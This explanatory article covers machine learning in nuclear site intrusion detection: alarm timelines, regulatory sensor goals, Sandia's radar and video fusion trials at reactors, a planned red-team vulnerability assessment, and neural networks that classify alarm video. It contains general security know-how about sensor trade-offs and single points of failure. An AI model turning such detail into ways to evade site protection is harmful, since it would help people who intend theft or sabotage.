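# Machine learning in the physical protection of nuclear facilities

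## How a nuclear site detects an intruder

Physical protection is the branch of nuclear security that deals with people who try to steal nuclear material or sabotage a nuclear facility. Power reactors, fuel plants and spent fuel stores each have a physical protection system made up of fences, hardened doors, intrusion sensors, cameras, badge readers, searches at the gate, guards, and the procedures that coordinate them. The regulator sets the standard for the system with a design basis threat, which describes the tactics, skills and equipment of the adversary the site must be able to defeat.

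For decades, engineers mostly wrote explicit rules for when detection equipment should turn a disturbance into an alarm, and a person then judged what the alarm meant. Some nuclear sites now have machine learning software, which is fitted to examples instead and can sort camera images, recognise faces or combine readings from many sensors. The main purpose of an alarm is to give guards enough time to stop an intruder, so whether the software makes a site more secure depends on how well it serves that purpose.

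### Detection, delay and response

A physical protection system has three functions. Detection means discovering what the adversary is doing, delay means slowing him down, and response means guards stopping him. *Nuclear Power Plant Security Assessment Technical Manual* (Whitehead, Potter and O'Connor, 2007), a Sandia National Laboratories guide for companies applying to build US reactors, places all three on one timeline. After the adversary begins his task, a sensor raises the first alarm, then someone judges the alarm to be real, and then enough guards arrive to interrupt him. The system works if they interrupt him before he finishes.

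Delay helps the guards only after the first alarm. A wall that takes ten minutes to cut through may deter some people, but it gives the guards no extra time if nobody knows that the cutting has begun. Even an excellent sensor at the last door may be useless, because too little time remains for the guards to get there. Whitehead and colleagues therefore prefer to judge a system by what they call timely detection, the probability of detecting the adversary while the guards still have time to interrupt him, rather than by the total delay along his path or the total probability of detecting him along it. The critical detection point is the last point on the path where detection still leaves the guards enough time.

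An example with invented figures shows the difference. Suppose the guards take 300 seconds to arrive after an alarm, including the time someone needs to judge it, and the path to the target has sensors in three places.

| Place of the alarm | Probability of detection | Delay still ahead of the intruder |
|---|---|---|
| Perimeter fence | 0.72 | 390 seconds |
| Outer door | 0.50 | 330 seconds |
| Inner door | 0.90 | 120 seconds |

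The chance that at least one of the three places yields a detection is 1 − (0.28 × 0.50 × 0.10), or about 0.99. But an alarm at the inner door, which has the best sensor on the path, comes three minutes too late. The outer door is therefore the critical detection point, and the chance of timely detection is 1 − (0.28 × 0.50) = 0.86. If the person judging the alarms takes 40 seconds longer, the guards need 340 seconds and an alarm at the outer door also comes too late. The chance of timely detection then falls to 0.72, although every sensor performs as before.

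The multiplication assumes that the sensors miss independently. If a single fault or trick can make two of them miss at once, the true figure is lower. After interrupting the adversary, the guards still have to win. Whitehead and colleagues treat winning as a separate probability, that of neutralisation, which they define as the share of engagements that end with the adversary killed, captured or fleeing.

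### One alarm, from the fence to the guards

Many perimeters use microwave sensors. A common type has a transmitter at one end of a strip of ground and a receiver at the other. When the strip is empty, the receiver picks up a steady signal. A person who enters the beam blocks some of the signal and reflects some of it, which raises or lowers the level at the receiver and triggers an alarm.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the country's civil nuclear sites, describes perimeter sensors in Regulatory Guide 5.44. The third revision, *Perimeter Intrusion Alarm Systems* (1997), sets out methods that NRC staff accept, though a site may propose others. The guide divides the perimeter into zones, each with its own alarm, so an alarm also gives a location. A zone should generally be no longer than 100 metres, so that a person standing at one end can see all of it.

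The sensor's signal goes to the central alarm station, the staffed room where all alarms arrive. Electronics supervise the line, so cutting or bridging it also triggers an alarm. As early as 1997, the NRC listed the playback of recorded signals among the tricks that this supervision should defeat. In the station, a tone sounds and a display shows the zone, and the same signal brings up the picture from the camera that covers it. *PPS Design* (2025), a set of training slides from the US Department of Energy's National Nuclear Security Administration, describes an operator who monitors the sensors, the access controls, the video system and the barriers that guards can activate, and also talks to the response force.

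The operator now has to decide whether an intruder caused the alarm and, if so, how many people there are, where they are and what they are carrying. This step, called assessment, is where operators have the most difficulty, and they often have time only for a glance. The NRC asks that the operator be able to assess the zone before a running intruder can leave the camera's view. Its guide defines running as 5 metres per second and specifies a clear strip of 6.1 metres on either side of a single barrier, so an intruder could cover the 12 metres in under three seconds, plus the time needed to cross the barrier. The NRC therefore advises adding more obstacles where the view is too brief, or recording video continuously so that the operator can replay the moments before and after the alarm.

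If the operator judges the alarm to be real, a message goes to the response force. Whitehead and colleagues count this as another possible point of failure, since guards may mishear the first call and understand the situation only after the second or third. The guards then collect their equipment, travel, and take up position either between the adversary and his target or at the adversary's location. All of these steps use up the delay that the barriers provide.

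### What counts as detection

The NRC and the Department of Energy use the word "detection" for different things. According to Horowitz's *Topical Report for DMA* (2026), the NRC means only that the sensor system has raised an alarm, and it treats assessment separately. The Department of Energy calls the first step sensing and reserves "detection" for sensing followed by assessment. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses the Department of Energy's meaning in its 2021 technical guidance. Documents do not always follow the usage of the agency they are connected to. The manual by Whitehead and colleagues is for NRC applicants but uses the Department of Energy's meaning, while 2024 slides from Sandia National Laboratories, which works for that department, use "detection" for the sensor's part alone.

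The Department of Energy's usage is the more convenient, because it gives the two steps two names, and "detection" has that sense from here on. With it comes a formula:

probability of detection = probability of sensing × probability of correct assessment

The second factor is the probability that the operator recognises an intruder after an alarm sounds. The National Nuclear Security Administration states that "there is no detection without assessment." If sensors raise an alarm for 90% of intruders, and operators correctly assess 80% of those alarms, the probability of detection is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so 28% of intruders go undetected.

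The product also shows which improvements would help most. Better sensors that catch 99% of intruders would lift the result from 0.72 to 0.79, while raising correct assessment from 80% to 95% would lift it to about 0.86. A fuller version of the formula in the same slides adds the time that communication and assessment take, and the rate of nuisance alarms. These matter because a late assessment may be worthless, and an operator who receives many harmless alarms may judge the next one less carefully.

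The NRC divides harmless alarms into nuisance alarms, which have an identified cause that poses no threat, such as an animal, wind or rain, and false alarms, which have no apparent cause. The distinction is useful because, as Horowitz notes, unexplained alarms may point to a fault in the equipment. The IAEA instead defines false alarms as nuisance alarms that the equipment itself generates, through poor design or a failed component. An alarm that a technician has traced to a loose connection is therefore false under the IAEA's definition but arguably a nuisance alarm under the NRC's. Published alarm rates can be compared only if one knows which definition each uses. The discussion below uses the NRC's definitions.

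### The design goals of Regulatory Guide 5.44

In the United States, engineers usually measure a perimeter system against the figures in the third revision of the guide. Horowitz, speaking in April 2026, still presented those figures as the current guidance, with a fourth revision to come. The NRC's *Perimeter Intrusion Alarm Systems* (2023) is the draft of that revision.

The system should sense a person weighing at least 35 kilograms who crosses the perimeter by running, walking, crawling, jumping or rolling. It should do so with a probability of 90% at 95% confidence, which requires enough test results to support the figure as well as a capable sensor. It should also produce no more than one false alarm and one nuisance alarm per zone per day. The 90% refers to sensing alone, because the guide uses "detection" in the NRC's sense. A site that exactly meets the goal can therefore still have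 the probability of 0.72 given in the example.

These requirements conflict. A child can weigh 35 kilograms, but so can a large dog or a small deer, so a system that detects every body of that weight will also detect animals. The system must also cover a wide range of speeds, since the NRC defines crawling as movement at about 0.03 metres per second, roughly 160 times slower than the running speed it specifies. Electronics that ignored all slow changes would raise fewer alarms in drifting snow or gradual temperature changes, but they would also miss a crawling intruder.

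A 2-kilometre perimeter has at least 20 zones. At the permitted rate of one nuisance alarm per zone per day, 20 zones send the alarm station 20 nuisance alarms a day, or about 7,300 a year. If false alarms also run at their limit, the total is 14,600 a year, or one every 36 minutes. Real intrusions are very rare. Even if one occurred every ten years, operators would assess 73,000 nuisance alarms for each intruder, and someone who dismissed every alarm without looking would be right more than 99.99% of the time.

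With seven nuisance alarms in an eight-hour shift, operators have plenty of time to look at each. But they learn from experience, correctly, to expect a harmless alarm, and they must still catch the one exception within seconds. The alarms also arrive unevenly over the year. A storm can set off many zones within minutes, just when the cameras show least. Even the site's own tests offer limited practice. Under one of the NRC's two testing schemes, a member of the security force sets off every zone at least once a week, which makes over a thousand realistic alarms a year for 20 zones, but the tester tells the alarm station beforehand.

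The NRC treats the limit of one a day as a goal and expects what a site achieves to depend on local conditions. It advises sites to collect data for the first year after installing a system and then establish their own rates.

### Why greater sensitivity brings more nuisance alarms

A sensor measures a quantity such as microwave energy, vibration or heat, and raises an alarm when the change in it passes a threshold. Wind, rain, animals and passing lorries can cause changes as large as those a person causes, so no threshold separates intruders from everything else. Raising the threshold reduces the number of alarms from these other sources, but it also misses some intruders, especially careful ones who produce only faint signals.

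Electric field sensors respond when a body disturbs the field around a set of wires. According to the IAEA, making some of them more sensitive extends the sensing zone to as much as a metre beyond the wires. This makes the zone harder for a person to get around, but lightning, rain, small animals and the movement of the fence itself also set off more alarms.

The IAEA lists three ways to reduce nuisance alarms. A site can remove their causes, for instance by draining rainwater away from the sensors or putting up a fence to catch windblown vegetation. This takes money and upkeep but does not make the sensors less sensitive. The site can also lower the sensitivity, though the sensors may then miss an intruder. Or it can filter the alarms. The oldest filter is an AND gate, a circuit that raises an alarm only if two different sensors respond at about the same time.

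Whitehead and colleagues give the arithmetic for the gate. If two sensors produce nuisance alarms at rates N₁ and N₂ per hour, independently and at random, and the gate requires both to respond within T minutes, the combined rate is

N(AND) = (T/60) × N₁ × N₂

An AND gate raises an alarm only when both sensors respond within a set window. If two sensors each produce one nuisance alarm an hour, or 24 a day, a gate with a one-minute window lets through one every 60 hours, or 0.4 a day, which is well within the NRC's goal. But the gate also misses more intruders than either sensor alone. If each sensor senses 90% of intruders, and they miss independently, both respond to only 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. An OR gate, which raises an alarm when either sensor responds, would sense 99% but produce 48 nuisance alarms a day.

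Making each sensor more sensitive can recover the lost sensing. If each has a 95% probability of sensing an intruder, the AND gate has a probability of just over 90%. If that doubles the nuisance rate of both sensors to two an hour (the doubling is a guess for this example), the gate passes 1.6 nuisance alarms a day. This misses the goal of one, but either sensor alone would now produce 48. The combination is therefore much better than a single sensor, provided that the nuisance alarms are independent. They are not independent when a gale shakes the fence and blows debris through the beam. The sensors' responses to an intruder may not be independent either. The IAEA points out that microwave and passive infrared sensors respond best to movement in different directions, so when the two share a housing, an intruder will seldom move in the best direction for both. It suggests mounting them separately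 where the site needs a higher probability of sensing.

The gate combines two yes-or-no answers, which uses more information about the event than one threshold can, but still very little. The moving object's path, shape and gait, and whether it stops to graze, all help to tell a person from a deer. The sensors and cameras may already record these details, but it is difficult to write a rule that uses them.

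### Where learned components enter

A learned component is software whose behaviour developers fit to data instead of writing it out completely as rules. The AND gate is a rule, so an engineer can read it, state what it will do with any input, and work out its nuisance rate on paper. To build a learned image classifier, by contrast, developers collect many labelled pictures of people, animals and empty fences, and a training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers mostly match the labels. The NRC asks sites to record the settings of their sensors' adjustable parameters and to justify changes, but a classifier may have millions of such numbers that nobody chose individually. Its quality has to be judged by testing it in conditions that resemble those at the fence.

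Such components can enter the system at several points, including sensor fusion. Horowitz describes Deliberate Motion Analytics, a Sandia algorithm that combines sensors such as radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and video, and distinguishes intruders from natural causes by how purposeful the movement is. Fusion need not involve learning, as the AND gate shows, but it leaves the same uncertainty about whether the alarms that the software suppresses really were harmless.

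Another is the classification of camera images, where the software's position matters as much as its accuracy. A classifier that works beside the operator, marking a picture as "probably a person", can raise the probability of correct assessment and shorten the time it takes. One that discards alarms it classifies as animals before the operator sees them adds a third factor to the formula. If it passes on 95% of real intrusions, the earlier figures give a detection probability of only 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.68. The filter is worth using only if operators assess alarms more accurately when they have fewer of them. In this example, their rate of correct assessment would have to rise from 80% to more than 84% just to make up the loss. That might well happen, but confirming it would require testing the operators as well as the classifier.

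At the gate, biometric devices compare a person's face, finger or eye with a stored record. Whitehead and colleagues measure entry control by the rates at which it admits impostors and refuses people with valid credentials, and by the number of authorised people it lets through per unit of time. There is a similar trade-off to the one at the perimeter, since a stricter match keeps out more impostors but also holds up more staff.

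The remaining use of machine learning is to detect insiders, who are authorized to be on the site. Whitehead and colleagues observe that an insider may start at any point along the path to the target, so the fence and its sensors may not detect him. His badge is valid and his face matches the one on file, but he might give himself away by using a door he has no work behind, coming in at an unusual hour, or repeatedly departing from his routine in small ways. Software can learn what is usual for a person or a job and flag the exceptions. Most exceptions have innocent explanations, but each nuisance alarm concerns a particular employee, whom someone at the site then has to clear.

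## Sandia's sensor fusion system and its trials at US reactors

Sandia National Laboratories and Management Sciences, a small company in Albuquerque, developed Deliberate Motion Analytics (DMA), the fusion algorithm that looks for purposeful movement. According to a Management Sciences presentation, *Advanced Sensor Fusion Using Low-Cost Sensors for Dramatic Physical Security Cost Reduction* (Blemel, 2024), DMA began as a filter for nuisance and false alarms and grew into a system that tracks whatever sets off the sensors. Nearly all the published results come from these two developers.

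Such a filter lets a site use sensors that would produce too many nuisance alarms on their own. Radar measures distance accurately and works in fog, but *New Security Concepts for Advanced Reactors* (Evans, Russell and Cipiti, 2022) reports that most radars in ten years of testing could produce 100 to 1,000 nuisance alarms in under an hour of light rain and windblown foliage. Cameras do not measure distance, so a drop of water running down the lens can look like a large object far away, where a radar covering the same ground would detect nothing.

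### From a radar hit to an alarm

A traditional perimeter sensor covers a narrow strip and raises one alarm at one point. A radar or camera can cover the full width of the perimeter, so a person crossing it sets off a series of hits, each with a time and a position. *VMD fused radar* (Russell, Small and colleagues, 2018), Sandia's patent on an early version of the system, describes between 5 and 100 hits in one crossing. VMD stands for video motion detection. In the patent's example, the radar reports once a second and the video software ten times a second. Later versions can also use lidar and thermal video.

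The software first looks for clusters, which are groups of hits close together in space and time. Wind and rain cause hits across the whole area, and some of these fall close together by chance. The patent describes simulating this background many times to estimate how often chance alone would produce a cluster of a given size. Clusters that would rarely occur by chance deserve further attention.

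The software next joins hits into tracks, but it is often unclear which hit belongs to which object. Multi-hypothesis tracking therefore keeps several explanations open, such as one walker and some noise, two walkers, or noise alone. If the software chose one immediately, it might assign a walker's latest hit to a waving branch and lose the walker. For each explanation, a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating position and velocity from imperfect measurements, predicts where the object should appear next. A hit near the predicted place makes that explanation more probable. *A Novel Architecture for Intrusion Detection Based On "Deliberate Motion Analytics"* (Russell, Stern and Blemel, 2022) lists postponing decisions among the key ideas of DMA, which concentrates on imminent threats and leaves other cases open while more information may still arrive.

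Each track then has a set of features, such as its position, speed and heading, the number of hits in it, and how many of those came from one sensor or from both. A dynamic Bayesian network, which is a model of how probabilities change as evidence comes in over time, combines them into a degree of belief that the motion is deliberate. In its simplest form the calculation multiplies odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio of each piece of evidence

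The likelihood ratio is how much more often a person produces that piece of evidence than wind, rain or an animal does. Suppose, with invented figures, that one track in 10,000 is a person. A steady heading towards the site is 20 times as common for people as for other causes, a steady walking pace 10 times, and agreement between radar and camera 50 times. Multiplying these ratios gives 10,000, which raises the odds that the track is a person to about even. If another few seconds of the same behaviour add a ratio of 20, the probability rises to about 95%. Multiplying the ratios assumes the pieces of evidence are independent, while a Bayesian network can also represent links between them.

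DMA uses a track's speed and position to estimate when the object will reach the inner fence, which determines how long the software can wait before raising an alarm. A slow crossing leaves time to collect many more hits, while a fast one leaves a few seconds. When the belief is strong enough, DMA closes a dry contact switch, a signal that alarm stations already accept from other sensors. A camera with visible-light and thermal imaging turns to the position so that the operator can assess the alarm. Russell and colleagues show a 15-hour recording full of raw radar alarms, in which DMA raised only two alarms, both for people crossing the zone.

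### When one sensor is enough

A fixed AND or OR rule trades missed intruders against nuisance alarms, and it also performs poorly when conditions change. For example, if a radar and a camera each detect 90% of intruders and low sun blinds the camera, the AND rule detects no one, while the OR rule still detects the radar's 90%. In a rainstorm, however, the OR rule raises a nuisance alarm whenever the radar detects rain.

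DMA has no fixed rule of this kind. In the patent, hits that radar and camera report together can build up the case for an alarm, but a long enough series from one sensor is also sufficient, so the system can still raise an alarm if the other sensor fails. One sensor can be enough because it has many chances to detect the same object along a track. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an intruder takes 40 seconds to cross, the radar scans once a second, and each scan has a 50% chance of registering him. A rule that requires at least 10 hits in 40 scans will miss him about once in 3,000 crossings. If random noise produces a hit at the expected place in 2% of scans, it will satisfy the same rule in about five of every billion 40-scan series.

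Real noise is harder to rule out, because a bush in the wind produces repeated hits. Those hits stay in the same place, so the movement of the track helps distinguish them from an intruder. Animals are harder to distinguish, because a deer walking towards a fence moves persistently, at a human pace and, in a sense, deliberately.

### How much of it is learned

Sandia has described DMA differently over the years. *Performance of DMA Fused Radar and Video* (Russell, 2021) lists machine learning, probabilistic techniques, multi-hypothesis tracking and dynamic Bayesian networks, and the developers' slides from 2022 and 2023 have much the same list. Evans and colleagues call DMA a deterministic approach that identifies and scores features of motion. The slides Sandia presented in April 2026, *Security Systems of the Future for SMRs and Microreactors* (Russell, 2026), have "Using AI" in the subtitle.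 They list Bayesian techniques, clustering and multi-hypothesis tracking, but not machine learning.

These descriptions can all be accurate, because "AI" is a loose term that covers Bayesian methods, and the probabilities in a Bayesian network can come from an engineer's judgement or from data. The slides that mention machine learning do not identify which part the developers trained, or on what recordings. DMA seems to be mainly an engineered tracking and scoring system, though some of its values may be learned. The distinction matters when the system moves to a new site, because values fitted to recordings from the New Mexico desert may not suit a Minnesota winter.

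Machine learning may also be used before the fusion step. The video hits come from commercial video analytics, and Evans and colleagues note that developers in that field have applied neural networks and other machine learning to reduce nuisance alarms. A site could therefore use machine learning in its perimeter system even if DMA were entirely rule-based, and an update to the camera software could change what the fusion algorithm receives.

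### Tests on Sandia's own ground

The longest record of nuisance alarms comes from a 2015 test of radar and video analytics in a traditional perimeter with two fences. Russell (2023), in *Deliberate Motion Analytics (DMA)*, reports that the two sensors produced over 150,000 nuisance alarms between July and December, while the fused system raised one. The raw total may be a slip, because Russell gives the same figure for a much shorter test in the desert, where an itemised count supports it. The fused system's single alarm is the more important number, and it is far below the goal of one a day. The fused system also exceeded the Department of Energy's detection requirements for runners, walkers and crawlers. On one rainy day in a perimeter of this type, radar and video raised about 5,000 alarms and the fused system raised none.

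In the desert test, the sensors were outside the fence, on unlevelled, uncleared ground. Sandia sent simulated intruders across a front of 100 metres, on parallel paths mostly about 3 metres apart. They walked at 0.3 metres per second, ran at 3 metres per second or more, crawled on hands and knees, or crawled on their bellies. They made 35 attempts with each gait, and the system sensed all 140. For each gait, Sandia calculates a probability of sensing of 92% at 95% confidence. The minimum running speed was well below the NRC's 5 metres per second.

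The nuisance data from the desert are much more limited, covering only 28 hours. In that time the radar produced 15,388 nuisance alarms and the video analytics 143,211, mostly from weather, while DMA produced none. Russell suspected a faulty camera or an unstable tower, since one camera swayed in the wind and generated roughly a million alarms a day, ten times as many as the other. The team's analysis software could not handle the volume of data. He wrote at the time that it was "premature to specify NAR [nuisance alarm rate] performance". According to the April 2026 slides, which include the 28-hour figure, the results exceed the Department of Energy's perimeter requirements.

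Simple statistics support Russell's earlier caution. If nuisance alarms occur at random, a system that averages one a day has a 31% chance of running 28 hours without any. Zero alarms in that time rule out, at 95% confidence, only rates above about 2.6 a day. The result shows that DMA removes a great deal of noise, but not that the system meets the goal of one nuisance alarm a day.

Sandia ran 576 intrusion tests for a simulated small modular reactor, a compact type that manufacturers would build largely in factories. The intruder approached at right angles to the perimeter in 408 tests, at a corner in 120, and diagonally in 48. This variety is useful for testing an algorithm that scores heading, since a diagonal path approaches the site less directly. Russell again reports results above the Department of Energy's requirements.

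Detecting drones was a harder task for DMA. In 95 flights, Sandia paired each of three commercial radars with D-Fend, a passive radio receiver. D-Fend alone detected 25% of the drones and raised no nuisance alarms.

| Radar | Drones detected, radar alone | Drones detected, fused with D-Fend | Nuisance alarms a day, radar alone | Nuisance alarms a day, fused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magos | 23% | 42% | 60 | 2 |
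| EchoGuard | 54% | 67% | 509 | 4 |
| EchoShield | 80% | 88% | 33 | 2 |

Detection rose by between 8 and 19 percentage points (the 10% to 83% in Russell's summary are relative improvements), but even the best pair of sensors missed about one drone in eight. If the sensors missed drones independently, a plain OR gate, which raises an alarm whenever either sensor does, would detect 42%, 66% and 85% of them, almost what DMA achieved. But the OR gate would also pass on every nuisance alarm from the radars, including all 509 a day from EchoGuard, while DMA produced only two to four a day.

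### Pilots at working reactors

Utilities then let Sandia try the system at their plants. In *Overview of the Physical Security Pathway*, St. Germain and Osborn (2022) name American Electric Power and Entergy as partners and set a target of collecting at least four weeks of continuous data at two plants that year.

In February and March 2022, Sandia tested the system at the D.C. Cook plant on the shore of Lake Michigan, with a detection zone along the waterline. The system exceeded the Department of Energy's requirements for a two-fence perimeter except in detecting runners, which Russell said required a faster sensor. The patent helps explain why, since a radar that scans once a second can detect a person only about three times if they cross in three seconds. Over 61 hours, the radar produced thousands of nuisance alarms from weather, waves and wildlife. DMA filtered out all the alarms from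 weather and waves, but it let through too many from wildlife to meet the requirement.

In August 2022, during the rainy season, Sandia placed the sensors beyond the perimeter fence at Waterford 3 in Louisiana. The system exceeded the requirements for walkers, runners and simulated belly crawlers wherever the radar had a line of sight. Over 15 days, the radar produced thousands of nuisance alarms from rain and hundreds from birds. DMA passed none of the rain alarms and less than one bird alarm a day, which met the requirement.

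The two periods together fall well short of four weeks. In both, the algorithm removes almost all alarms caused by weather but has more trouble with those caused by animals. This is expected of software that looks for purposeful movement, and it suggests that results from one site will not carry over to another with different wildlife.

In January 2024, Sandia issued a report on a third pilot, at Monticello in Minnesota. *Plan for the Vulnerability Analysis of Deliberate Motion Analytics Algorithm* (Russell, 2025) cites the pilot as a test in a two-fence perimeter but gives no figures. It reports that DMA improved detection and reduced nuisance alarms in every environment with complete results. This is consistent with the shortfalls at D.C. Cook, because a system can perform much better than its sensors alone and still fail the standard.

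As of September 2025, Sandia was still testing a version for cooling-water intakes and had no final results. Lidar and cameras detect a swimmer lying flat on the surface, and sonar detects one who is mostly or fully underwater. In *Detecting Waterborne Threats*, Pickrell (2025) reports over 230 swim tests in the 2024 fiscal year and a planned pilot at the Crane Clean Energy Center in Pennsylvania. He describes DMA as using "a form of AI".

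### The estimate of a 40% saving

Sandia promotes DMA largely as a way to make perimeters cheaper, especially for small reactors that cannot spread the cost of security over much electricity. Evans and colleagues estimate the savings by comparing two paper designs for a square site with sides of 400 metres. The traditional design would cost about $4.5 million to build and has two fences 10 metres apart, with microwave sensors, fixed cameras, lighting, and trenches for power and communications. The DMA design would cost about $2.65 million, roughly 40% less. It has a central radar and a movable camera, a single outer fence, and a clear zone 40 metres wide, with no perimeter lights or trenches.

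These are the developer's estimates, based on a construction cost manual and advertised prices, and they cover construction only. *Advancing Intrusion Detection Sensor Performance Using Deliberate Motion Analytics*, a conference paper by Russell and Stern of the same team, puts the saving on purchase and installation at 50%. On a square site of this size, the wider clear zone covers about 7 hectares, against 1.6 for the traditional design. The extra land may matter little in open country but a great deal on a cramped industrial plot. The wider zone also gives the operator longer to assess an alarm, because a runner at the NRC's speed needs eight seconds to cross 40 metres and two to cross 10.

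Most of the saving comes from removing parts of the conventional perimeter, so it depends on the weakest evidence. The six months with one nuisance alarm were recorded at a conventional perimeter with two fences. For sensors on open ground beyond the fence, the longest recording that Russell described in 2023 lasted 15 days. Evans and colleagues called for longer recordings in different environments before drawing firm conclusions. A US reactor that removed the inner fence and its isolation zone would also need exemptions from the NRC's current rules.

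Concentrating the equipment also makes the loss of a sensor more serious. A traditional perimeter with 17 sectors loses only one sector when a sensor fails, whereas in the centralised design a single act could disable the sensor on which the whole perimeter depends. Horowitz asks whether the loss of the sensor might itself count as detection, and how the operator would then find out where the attack was coming from. He lists redundant assessment as an unresolved issue. Additional radars and cameras would provide it but would reduce the saving.

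### The vulnerability assessment

In all these trials, the simulated intruders followed planned paths and moved in set ways. A real intruder who knew about the system would try to avoid being recognized as an intruder. When Sandia discussed its results with the NRC in July 2024, the regulator asked for a vulnerability assessment to find out whether DMA had unacceptable weaknesses that the earlier tests had not revealed.

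Russell's plan of September 2025 places the tests at Sandia's sensor test centre, on rough ground with mown vegetation, and uses a radar, a lidar and a thermal imager. Testing starts with baseline runs at 11 positions across the zone to check that everything works. The testers walk, run, and drag a 12-inch aluminium sphere that stands in for crawling, jumping and rolling. The sphere reflects less radar energy than a person on their belly (Russell estimates a radar cross-section of 0.07 square metres against 0.1), so it is a cautious substitute when testing the radar. It is less clearly a cautious substitute when testing the thermal imager, which responds to heat.

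After that, a team of Sandia security specialists and the algorithm's developers learns how the sensors and software work, proposes ways to get past them, tries these in the field and repeats the process. A wider group then does the same. Russell regards the NRC's security specialists as essential to this group, and also planned to invite the Department of Energy's Composite Adversary Team, the Defense Department's Joint Ember Immune Team and staff from other national laboratories. Because travel budgets were uncertain, his plan allowed outsiders to suggest attacks by video conference for Sandia to carry out. The tests would still use the outsiders' ideas but would be less independent, since the developers would be running the attacks on their own system.

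If an intruder goes undetected, the team has to find out whether a sensor failed to register him or whether DMA received the hits and discarded them. A sensor's blind spot may be harmless if another sensor covers it, and a site can add or replace sensors, but a scoring error could recur wherever the algorithm is used. Any correction to the software requires new baseline tests, because a change that closes one gap may raise more alarms for animals or miss intruders the old version detected.

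The assessment covers physical intrusion only. Most of the DMA code was still in development and written in Python, and Russell judged it not ready for a cyber vulnerability analysis. Before that analysis, Sandia intended to rewrite the code in a more robust language such as C++ or Rust and take it through the federal government's risk management framework for information systems. Russell said in April 2026 that a commercial version was due for completion in September 2028. The teams would therefore be attacking a prototype, and even a good result would have to be at least partly repeated on the product that a reactor would install. Until the cyber analysis is done, the evidence will not cover an adversary who tampers with the software or the data it receives.

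Outsiders will probably never see the details of any weakness. Russell expected a report marked as controlled unclassified information, which US agencies restrict but do not classify, with a secret appendix for the weaknesses. The number of detections and misses would not be classified, but a description of each attack and its outcome might be, since an adversary could learn from it what works. Secrecy also complicates repairs, because the staff of Management Sciences, which wrote the code, have no security clearances. Sandia had to ask its classification office how the company could fix a fault it was not allowed to know about.

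Russell planned the multi-agency tests for March or April 2026, and Sandia's slides from the end of April listed June as the completion date. As of early October 2026, there appears to be no public statement that the assessment has finished or of its findings. This absence is weak evidence of how the tests went, because the report would be restricted even if every attack had failed.

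## Neural networks that judge alarm video

DMA recognises intruders mainly by how they move. An operator looking at a camera picture can also tell a person from a fox by shape. Software that could also use shape would help with assessment.

Older video motion detectors compare each new frame with a stored image of the empty scene and raise an alarm if enough pixels have changed. They are fast, but Dubal, Mahadev and colleagues, who work for a video analytics company, point out in *Deployment of Customized Deep Learning based Video Analytics On Surveillance Cameras* (2018) that they cannot tell a moving shadow or leaf from a person. A convolutional neural network, the usual type for images, detects visual patterns instead. Its first layers respond to edges and textures, later layers combine these into shapes such as limbs or wheels, and the last layer scores each possible label.

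### Sandia's experiments of 2017 and 2018

Training such a network from scratch takes a very large number of labelled pictures. Transfer learning instead adapts a network that another organisation has already trained on general photographs, using a much smaller set of labelled pictures from the new task. The origin of that network is then also a security question. Stubbs, Birch and colleagues (2017), in *Physical security assessment with convolutional neural network transfer learning*, applied this method to security video at Sandia. Their network judged each frame separately, so it could still detect a person who had stopped moving. They also suggested retraining it periodically, since operators already label a site's alarms as part of their daily work.

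A year later, in *Physical Security Assessment Using Temporal Machine Learning*, Galiardi, Verzi and colleagues proposed placing a network between the sensors and the operator. When a fence sensor raises an alarm, the video leading up to it goes to the network first. If the network gives a high score to a harmless cause, the system logs the alarm without displaying it. If the score is lower, the operator receives a warning with the software's best guess. If the network gives a high score to an intrusion, the system alerts the operator.

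The team tested only the classification step. Their footage came from i-LIDS, a British government video library, and showed a fence line by day and night, in sun and rain, with animals and with people who walked, ran or rolled. Each clip was labelled "person" or "background". A network already trained on general images turned every frame into a list of features, and a second network processed the lists in order. The second network was either a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which learns what information to keep from earlier frames, or a liquid state machine, which passes the sequence through a fixed, randomly connected network and trains only its output layer.

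A sequence of frames should help because a dark shape in one frame may be a bush, a shadow or a crouching person, and the next second of video often shows which it is. Galiardi and colleagues varied how many frames they took from each 50-frame (two-second) stretch of i-LIDS video.

| Frames used from two seconds of video | Accuracy, LSTM | Accuracy, liquid state machine |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 92.9% | 92.2% |
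| 25 | 93.1% | 92.2% |
| 10 | 93.1% | 92.3% |
| 5 | 90.8% | 91.5% |
| 2 | 89.4% | 91.3% |
| 1 | 88.0% | 90.6% |

Using ten frames instead of one cut the LSTM's error rate from 12% to about 7%. The choice of image network mattered more, since replacing Inception-v3, which produced these results, with the older GoogLeNet reduced the LSTM's accuracy from 93.1% to 86.2%. Galiardi and colleagues also acknowledge that the frame-by-frame method of Stubbs and colleagues had done better on the same kind of footage. That earlier network had been adapted to security video through transfer learning, whereas the 2018 team used Inception-v3 without retraining it. Adapting the network to the footage it will judge may therefore help more than giving it a sequence of frames.

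The 93.1% accuracy is the share of clips labeled correctly, not the nuisance alarm rate. If the error rate were the same for both classes, the filter would remove about 6,800 of the 7,300 yearly nuisance alarms at the 20-zone perimeter, but it would also hide 7 of every 100 intrusions that the sensors had caught. Sandia's design should hide fewer intrusions because it suppresses an alarm only when the score is high. A site would need the error rate for those high-scoring alarms, which the paper does not give.

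The filter also has fewer chances to raise a false alarm because it judges video only after another sensor has raised an alarm. A network that watched one camera continuously would judge 43,200 two-second clips a day, so even a false alarm rate of 1% would produce 432 alarms. To stay within one false alarm a day, it could misjudge only about one empty clip in 43,000. This is one reason to let radar detect and the camera confirm. *Key technologies and application for radar and smart video fusion* (Fu, Liao and colleagues, 2023) also describes this arrangement.

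### From a picture to an alarm

Sandia's networks labelled a whole clip, whereas an object detector also finds where in the frame the object is. For each frame it produces rectangular boxes, each with a label such as "person" or "car" and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The software discards boxes that score below a threshold and merges those that overlap on the same object. A thermal frame goes through the same process, except that each pixel holds one value for heat instead of three for colour. Detections scored 0.9 may be wrong far more often than one time in ten, especially on scenes unlike the training data, because the score is not necessarily a probability.

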